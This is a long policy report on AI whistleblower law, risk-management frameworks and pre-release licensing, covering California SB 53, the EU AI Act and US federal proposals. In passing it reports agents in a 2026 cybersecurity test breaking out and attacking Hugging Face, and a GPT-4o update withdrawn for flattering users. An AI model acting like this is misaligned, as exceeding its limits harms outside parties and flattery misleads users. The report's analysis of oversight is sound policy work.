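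### Gebru, OpenAI and the "right to warn"

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. The paper warned that large language models use a lot of energy and repeat prejudices in the text they learn from. Google wanted her to withdraw it or take its employees' names off it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper did not accuse Google of breaking the law, so a whistleblower statute that covers only reports of illegal conduct would not have protected her for writing it.

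In October 2021 California's governor signed the Silenced No More Act. Ifeoma Ozoma had campaigned for it after breaking her non-disclosure agreement with Pinterest to describe racial discrimination there. The act stops employers from using settlement and severance agreements to silence workers about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts in the workplace. It mainly covers how a company treats its staff, so it may not help someone who reveals that the company's product discriminates against people outside the company.

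OpenAI's agreements went beyond ordinary confidentiality, which forbids people to reveal inside information. They also included non-disparagement terms, which forbid any criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

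That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws did not cover risks not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms, create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and tolerate public disclosure if that channel failed. The risks they listed included entrenched inequality and misinformation as well as human extinction.

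Whether people worried about present harms or catastrophic risk, they had reason to want whistleblowers protected. In a December letter, the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and other groups praised AI whistleblowers for raising alarms about risks to children. They urged Congress not to override state AI laws, partly because doing so would remove whistleblower protections.

### What the three texts protect

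SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, adds a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code. Article 87 of the AI Act (EU, 2024) applies an existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. In May 2025, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal bill.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
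|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Protects reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business |
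| Data workers at an outside firm | No | Yes, if EU law governs their contracts | Against their own employer, but not clearly against the AI developer |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
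| To whom | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the AI Office, and the public in some circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

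California has the narrowest definition of who is protected. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people eligible. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents can still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, to report that the company broke SB 53, but not to report a danger that breaks no law.

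Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites an earlier law that protected people who reported fraud at listed companies. Two senators who had written the protections complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, and Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

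The federal bill could have a similar problem with outside testers and data workers. Gitau and colleagues point out that someone at an independent evaluation organisation may see a laboratory misreport its results, but the laboratory is not her employer. The bill would stop her own organisation from punishing her, but it would not clearly stop the laboratory from cutting off her access or asking her organisation to take her off the project. The same applies to someone who labels data for an outside firm. Her firm could not fire her for telling a regulator about a danger, but the bill does not list the laboratory's own safety team among the people she may tell.

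In Europe, people who work with AI providers can report problems to the AI Office through an online tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says that anyone who learns of a problem through their work may use the tool, including contractors and suppliers. But only people whose contracts come under EU law are protected from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco or a data worker in Nairobi would usually have to rely on the AI Office to keep their name secret. Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

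All three texts make it easier to prove retaliation. In California, an employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The federal bill borrows a similar test from aviation law. Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* explains that under the EU directive, the employer must show that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report.

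An employee who wins a retaliation case may still end up worse off. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, loses her job for a year, and forfeits $2 million in shares. Double back pay under the federal bill would give her $600,000. She could also claim damages for the shares, but Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. They also want the bill to protect immigration status, since a foreign employee who loses her job may lose her visa too.

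### A dangerous test and a biased hiring tool

Suppose a safety engineer at a frontier developer expects agents in a planned cybersecurity test to break out and attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. She tells the authorities before the test begins.

SB 53 protects an engineer's warning about a danger only if she reasonably believes the danger could reach the law's catastrophe threshold. The damage from the break-in at Hugging Face was apparently far below that threshold, so an engineer who predicted the break-in accurately but expected nothing worse might have had no protection. If the test also violated the company's published safety framework, she could have reported that violation instead.

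The federal bill has no numerical threshold, but Gitau and colleagues warn that its phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could let a company point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the engineer has no protection. Early warnings would be especially vulnerable, because the company could say it was still deciding what to do. Removing the phrase would solve this problem and bring the bill into line with the rule that has covered federal employees for decades.

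In the EU, the engineer could report that her employer had breached its duties under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. But those duties may not cover a model still in testing.

A data scientist at a company that sells hiring software might find that the software recommends 30% of white applicants but only 20% of equally qualified Black applicants. SB 53's whistleblower chapter would not protect her, because her employer is not a frontier developer. Even at a frontier developer, her finding would not count as a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would still protect her in California, because discrimination in hiring is illegal.

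The federal bill would probably protect her, because a gap that large may breach federal civil rights law. The bill does not cover breaches of state law, so if she reported that the vendor had broken Illinois's law on AI in employment, she would need to believe that it had also broken a federal law. The bill also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI built into it, such as a word processor, and a vendor might argue that its software qualifies.

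EU law gives a worker who reports discriminatory hiring software less protection than its broad definition of a whistleblower suggests. The AI Act's rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2, 2027, so until then the worker may have no breach of the Act to report. The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers data protection, but not employment discrimination, so in the meantime the worker would need to find a privacy violation or rely on broader national law.

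SB 53's whistleblower chapter therefore addresses only catastrophic risk. The federal bill, as drafted, would address both present harms and catastrophic risk, and the EU's protection should do the same once the hiring rules take effect. There is wide agreement that AI companies should not silence their staff, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups back the federal bill. But California, the state that has legislated, protects only a small group of employees and a narrow set of warnings.

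### Trade secrets and mistaken alarms

Employers worry that staff will reveal valuable company secrets. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) raises this objection to a California bill that would pay people who report privacy violations between 15% and 33% of the money the state collects. It argues that employees could hand over sensitive information while the company was already fixing the problem. They would also be protected from retaliation even if their reports had no merit, which would make it legally risky to discipline them.

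The objection is weaker against SB 53 and the federal bill because neither offers a reward. Both also direct reports to officials or to people inside the company, so competitors should not see them. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

Federal law gives people immunity when they disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. A statute that protects such warnings should extend the immunity to them, because otherwise an engineer who is protected from dismissal could still be sued for the disclosure.

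Employees will sometimes be wrong, particularly about dangers nobody has seen before. The usual safeguard is to require a reasonable belief. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that people covered by the federal bill would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. This is sensible, because an employee seldom has all the evidence and an investigator can collect the rest. SB 53 also lets a company discipline an employee for unrelated misconduct while her case continues.

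A mistaken public accusation can do a company lasting damage, while a mistaken report to a regulator mostly wastes staff time, which is a good reason to protect official reports first. But officials may ignore a warning, and neither American text protects someone who then goes to the press. The EU directive does if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal bill.

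### Use so far

Little public evidence exists yet on how well these protections work. The California Attorney General does not have to start producing annual summaries of employees' reports until January 1, 2027, and the EU's protection from retaliation is only four months old. In September 2026, New York's Attorney General invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

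A recent dispute shows how the wording of a whistleblower law can determine whom it protects. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would make OpenAI prove its explanation only if she had warned of a catastrophe or a breach of the act. The federal bill might have covered her if she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger to public health and OpenAI had failed to respond to it.

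The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on December 1.

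Some employees have taken their warnings directly to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that these warnings drew a broader response from lawmakers than earlier ones from staff. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee for posting such a warning on social media.

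## Risk-management frameworks that list bias beside weapons and loss of control

A risk-management framework is a procedure for finding and reducing dangers while a company can still change its product. The table applies the usual five steps to a hypothetical general-purpose model that employers use to summarise job applications and biologists use to plan experiments.

| Step | Bias in hiring | Help with a biological weapon |
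|---|---|---|
| Identify | The model may write weaker summaries for some groups of applicants | An attacker may get help that he could not find or follow alone |
| Measure | Submit the same application under different names and compare the summaries | Give novices a harmless stand-in task and compare their success with and without the model |
| Treat | Hide names from the model, or retrain it | Block hazardous requests and monitor accounts |
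| Assign responsibility | Head of product | Head of security |
| Review | Repeat the test after each update or cluster of complaints | Repeat the test after each update or attempted misuse |

The steps are the same for both dangers, but the tests, the remedies and the people in charge are different.

### NIST's framework and its twelve risks

NIST released the best-known American framework, the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibility and company culture, "Map" identifies risks in their context, "Measure" assesses them, and "Manage" deals with them. Under "Govern", NIST recommends that companies document who does what, train their staff, and make senior executives responsible for decisions about risk.

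*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It advises companies to halt development and deployment safely if a system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

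In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists 12 risks in alphabetical order, so information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes first and harmful bias sixth. The list also includes privacy loss, false statements, abusive images and easier hacking. The profile suggests more than 200 actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

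Loss of control is not one of NIST's 12 risks. NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the risk of agents exceeding their limits would probably meet that test. The weapons entry is also dated, because it relies on studies that found models from 2024 or earlier offered little help beyond a search engine.

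NIST uses a similar baseline for both kinds of harm. The weapons studies compare a model with existing tools, and the profile's examples of bias are cases in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. This baseline suits weapons, where the concern is the risk a model adds, but it suits discrimination less well because a tool that rejects qualified women less often than the recruiters it replaced may still break the law.

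### Four compulsory risks in the EU code

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, signatories must assess a model's systemic risks before major decisions, such as releasing it or starting a large training run, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
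- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model until every identified risk is acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes.

Discrimination was the main risk downgraded during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third, in March 2025, moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. CDT, a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the EU AI Act itself gives both as examples of systemic risk. CDT thought the drafters had read the act too narrowly, as covering only risks caused by the most advanced capabilities. Bias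 is hard to include on that reading, because simple models discriminate too. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not show developers where to start investigating.

The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify possible risks, but must fully assess such a risk only if they conclude it is systemic.

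If hundreds of hiring tools run on one model and inherit its bias, the developer could call this a systemic risk because the flaw would affect applicants across Europe. Or it could end the assessment by arguing that older models have the same flaw, so the risk does not come from the new model's advanced capabilities. A developer cannot use that argument to avoid assessing weapons risks.

The code also gives companies more discretion in deciding whether a rights risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if such levels do not suit that risk.

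### Company frameworks for catastrophic risk alone

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks, but these need not mention discrimination. Some developers had already limited their frameworks in the same way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out most discrimination.

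OpenAI dealt with other harms through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. A company whose framework omits bias may still work on it, but has not promised in that framework to withhold a model because of bias.

| Framework | Discrimination | Weapons | Loss of control | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Listed | Listed | Not listed | NIST advises a halt; the company sets the limit |
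| EU code | Considered; fully assessed only if systemic | Always assessed | Always assessed | The company must make the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 | Not required | Required | Required | The company must do what its framework promises |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not covered | Biological and chemical | Partly, through self-improvement | Safeguards before release, and for the worst dangers during development |

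### Scoring a common harm and a rare disaster

A company that puts both kinds of harm in one framework needs a way to compare them. The usual method is to multiply likelihood by severity. Suppose bias in a hypothetical model costs 20,000 applicants an average of $5,000 each in lost earnings every year, or $100 million in total. The model could also help someone carry out a biological attack that causes $1 trillion of harm.

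| Yearly chance of an attack due to the model | Expected harm from an attack | Expected harm from bias | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $100 million | Attack |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $100 million | Tie |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million | Bias |

The ranking depends entirely on the probability of an attack, the same disputed figure that makes insurance premiums for AI catastrophes hard to set.

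Many companies rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, instead of estimating losses in dollars. Bias might get 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a score of 10, while the attack might get 1 and 5, for a score of 5. Bias then ranks first even if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, which would make the attack's expected harm ten times as large. The ranking is wrong because the scale treats the attack as only two and a half times as severe as the bias, when it would do 10,000 times as much damage. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such scores can be "worse than useless" when the most severe events are also the least frequent.

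Even a correct ranking of risks does not show where to spend money. Suppose $5 million of retraining would halve the bias, saving $50 million a year, while $5 million of extra monitoring would cut the chance of an attack by 2%. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the monitoring would save $20 million a year, so the retraining should come first even though the attack is the larger risk. Both would save far more than they cost, so a company with $10 million should do both.

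Companies often use separate thresholds to avoid depending on one disputed number. The company might withhold the model if it recommends any group of equally qualified applicants at less than 90% of the highest group's rate, or if it raises novices' success in the stand-in task by more than 20 percentage points. Testers can measure both without estimating how many attackers exist, and a good result on one test cannot make up for a bad one on the other.

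Setting a threshold still requires a judgement about probability. Someone who thinks attackers are common might set the limit at 5 points instead of 20. A company would also have to decide how to divide its engineers if the model fails both tests.

### Revisions since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its 2023 framework. The instruction did not mention discrimination or weapons, but it could lead NIST to cut a passage on prioritizing workforce diversity and inclusion when companies manage risks, which was still in NIST's online copy in July 2026. If NIST made the same cuts to the generative AI profile, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts would be the most likely to lose text, and the entry on harmful bias could lose some too.

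Business groups mostly want to keep the framework's structure. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to retain the core of the framework. They valued it as a "common language" and wanted it to remain voluntary, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). NIST said on its website in August that the revision was still in progress, and it does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

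Meanwhile NIST has added guidance on particular subjects, mostly to do with security:

- In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, which Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* says ranks protective measures from 1 to 3 by priority.
- In April 2026 NIST proposed a profile for operators of critical infrastructure.
- On October 22 it opened comments on a revised guide to technology risk. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends expressing different risks in comparable financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can divide resources between them. That would help with ordinary risks, but it would not settle the probability of a rare attack.
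- On November 24 it asked for comments on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

NIST still does some work on bias. When it removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in 2026, it planned one task group on bias and the limits of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By October the consortium also had a group on monitoring and containing agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The consortium therefore works on bias, weapons and loss of control, although NIST's own list of generative AI risks still omits loss of control.

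### Whether companies act on both kinds of risk

A combined list reduces harm only if companies change something because of it, and they have reasons to fill it in without changing anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) suggested that companies might be able to cite their adoption of NIST's practices in defence against claims of negligence or bias. Texas's 2025 AI law includes a version of this defence, which can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile or a similar framework. Such a defence rewards both real reviews and tidy paperwork, and a court would have to tell them apart. NIST warns that using its framework will not by itself give a company the right incentives.

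OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 treated the two kinds of harm differently. It reported scores on a standard bias test but set no pass mark for them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards under its *Preparedness Framework*. The bias test may still have influenced training, but readers could not tell what result would have delayed the release.

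Companies sometimes act on present harms, often after the public has encountered them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because other results looked good. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, much as it already did with catastrophic risks.

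Assigning responsibility doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

These well-known cases come from two large companies, so they cannot show how often firms act on either kind of risk. They suggest that setting a threshold with a stated consequence matters more than listing a risk. A better test would be to count how many findings of each kind led a company to delay a release, change a model or move staff. If a developer accepted 40 findings of bias in a year without changing anything, but added safeguards after each of its 5 findings about weapons, its framework would be addressing only catastrophic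 risk. The EU's AI Office could start this count with the reports companies must send it before release, but those reports will contain little about bias if the developer has decided that bias is not a systemic risk.

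## Licensing and government approval before release

Under a licensing system, a government agency decides whether an AI model is safe enough to release, a decision that companies otherwise make under risk frameworks they write themselves. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that an agency should license the most capable models.

That July, Markus Anderljung and co-authors, several of them at OpenAI, made a similar proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a developer whose model posed severe risks to public safety would have to meet safety standards before releasing it widely. Developers might also need a licence to train such a model, because someone could steal it before release or the developer might use it only internally.

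OpenAI's position has shifted since then. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In June 2026 the company called for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to run mandatory tests before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Congress had not passed a licensing law by early December 2026, and none of the three state frontier laws requires a licence.

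### Four kinds of control

Proposals that go by the name of "licensing" differ in what a developer must do before release:

| Control | What the developer does first | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Reports that the company or model exists | Keep track of it and respond to accidents | Arms makers' registration with the US State Department |
| Developer licence | Shows that the company is fit to operate | Refuse or withdraw the licence | Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed federal charters |
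| Model approval | Shows that a particular model meets a standard | Block the release or require changes | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act |
| Emergency power | Keeps the ability to shut the system down | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act |

Guha and colleagues point out that "registration" can really mean approval, since the US government registers a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits.

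An emergency power burdens companies least, because most will never receive an order, but it works only if officials notice the danger in time. Lieu's bill has large gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model would have no such earnings, so the government could not use the bill to stop it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it.

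### An approval from trigger to appeal

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, shows how approval of a model could work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes most of the steps:

- The trigger is the first release of a covered model, or its deployment after a substantial modification. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.
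- The evidence consists of the model itself and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer gives all of this to the National Security Agency (NSA).
- The standard concerns serious cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA examines whether the model could help with them and recommends safeguards.
- The decision is due within 30 days, or 60 if the NSA needs an extension. The developer generally has to carry out the recommendations before deployment.

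A complete licensing regime also needs an appeals process. The court would have to see the NSA's evidence, some of which would probably be classified, and rule before newer models made the dispute pointless. If only developers can appeal, courts will correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets members of the public comment on reactor licences and take part in hearings, and an AI regulator could do the same.

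Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through without examining them. If developers instead had to wait for a decision, a staff shortage would amount to a ban. Pressure to decide quickly can also weaken a review. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992, but 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence.

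### The case for deciding beforehand

The main argument for approval is that money cannot repair some harms, such as deaths. Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate a technology after a catastrophe. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They think regulation after a catastrophe would come too late for an AI system more capable than people. Someone who doubts that such a system will exist can still accept the argument when it is applied to biological weapons, since a developer cannot take back instructions that its model has given to an attacker.

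Some present harms are irreversible too. A regulator could test how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers before a company releases it. But Gottheimer's bill covers only cyberattacks and weapons, so it addresses catastrophic risk alone.

Approval before release can also come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, deals with this better. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). However, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

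### Standards, updates and staff

A regulator needs to know what a model will do before deciding whether it is safe. Crash tests work because they imitate common road accidents. Guha and colleagues object that a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, and that even its developer may not know what people will do with it.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes a similar objection for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that a drug's risks can be measured because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model can respond in unexpected ways to an almost unlimited range of requests. He concludes that a government certificate would give people false confidence.

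This objection is strong against certifying a model as safe in general, but weaker against a narrow test of whether the model can break into well-protected computers, because testers can have the model try it. For present harms, a regulator can instead approve particular uses. By October 2022 the FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, which it could do because each device had a defined purpose.

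Updates are harder to fit into an approval system. Under an approval rule, OpenAI could have restored the previous version of GPT-4o at once when it withdrew its flattering update, but a newly trained replacement might have had to wait for review. The FDA has begun letting medical device makers get limited future updates approved in advance. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's methods and timelines would suit frontier models.

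They also doubt that a single agency could hire enough experts or stop foreign developers from avoiding the rules. Gottheimer's choice of the NSA makes sense for cyberattacks and classified threats, but the agency has no special knowledge of discrimination or children's mental health.

### How fixed costs protect large companies

Requiring approval can also drive small companies out of the market. Suppose every company releases one model a year and earns a profit of 10% of its revenue before approval costs. Suppose also that the tests, paperwork and extra security cost $20 million per model, whatever the developer's size.

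| Annual revenue | Profit before approval | Cost of approval as a share of revenue | Profit after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | 0.1% | $1.98 billion |
| $500 million | $50 million | 4% | $30 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | 20% | A loss of $10 million |

The smallest company has to raise a lot of money, sell itself to a larger one or leave the market. Delay also hurts it more, because a 60-day review may hold up its only product, while a large company has others to sell.

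Large companies can make this worse by helping to write the standards, since they have the most staff to send to meetings. A standard modelled on one company's security system costs that company nothing extra but may force its rivals to rebuild theirs. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, the three companies are reportedly working on an industry standards body. The companies know a great deal about the risks, but they have an interest in what the standards require.

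With fewer companies left, users who dislike a chatbot's privacy terms have fewer alternatives, and AI workers have fewer employers competing for them. If most hiring tools run on the same model, a bias in that model affects more applicants. Licensing could then reduce catastrophic risk while increasing present harms, which would be a conflict of effect.

Lyons notes that Altman's 2023 request for licensing surprised economists less than most people, because established companies have often sought regulation that keeps out competitors. He doesn't doubt that Altman is sincerely concerned about safety. The table works the same way whatever Altman's motive was.

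### Licensing in other industries

Guha and colleagues cite a study that estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million. This figure includes research that companies would have to do anyway, so it doesn't show how much approval adds to the cost. Another study they cite found that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

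The evidence on occupational licensing is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in licensed occupations and lowered the wages of comparable unlicensed workers. Lobbying by doctors made states more likely to license health-care occupations. By one account, licensing and racist admission policies at unions and professional schools together excluded many Black Americans from medicine, plumbing and cosmetology.

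Licensing improved the quality of some health services that had previously been unregulated. Other research suggests that quality improves less with each further tightening of the requirements. These findings support a few requirements closely tied to serious dangers. But they are weak evidence about frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build it and one failure could affect millions of people.

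### Whether high thresholds protect small firms

Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt small companies. Existing laws suggest this would mostly work. The three state frontier laws reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If an approval law used the same threshold, the $100 million company in the example would pay nothing. The smallest covered company would pay 4% of its revenue, which would be a burden but still leave it a profit.

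However, the revenue threshold weakens safety, because a new laboratory with rich investors could build a very dangerous model before it had any revenue. Guha and colleagues make this point about a 2023 bill that would have licensed only large AI platforms, citing OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

A computing threshold with no revenue test would cover that laboratory without covering most small firms. A company that has spent $100 million on computing can probably afford another $20 million for approval. The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk has no revenue test, but its computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it affects more developers.

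Thresholds based on training compute may not work for long. Guha and colleagues argue that smaller models increasingly match larger ones. If a model trained for $5 million could one day help someone start a pandemic, regulators would either miss it or have to lower the threshold, and a $20 million approval would then cost four times as much as the training. High thresholds therefore prevent the conflict only while dangerous models remain expensive to build.

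### White House vetting in 2026

The Trump administration took up the idea after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump cancelled a signing planned for May 21 because he feared the order would weaken America's lead over China.

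Trump signed a voluntary version of the order on June 2. Companies may give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify, and the agencies help choose which "trusted partners" get early access.

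Anthropic, OpenAI and a trade group for software companies welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's wide discretion. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, he warned that the government could use that discretion against companies it is quarrelling with. One such company was Anthropic, which was suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

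Two anonymous sources in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said in July that the system had become less voluntary in practice, with the administration deciding which companies could use new frontier models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. By late June, some in the industry already wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

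CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said it was still unclear which models it covered. A small developer cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen, while the largest companies can ask the officials they already deal with what it requires.

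In late September, the White House moved towards self-policing with its voluntary accord. At a meeting on December 3, the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

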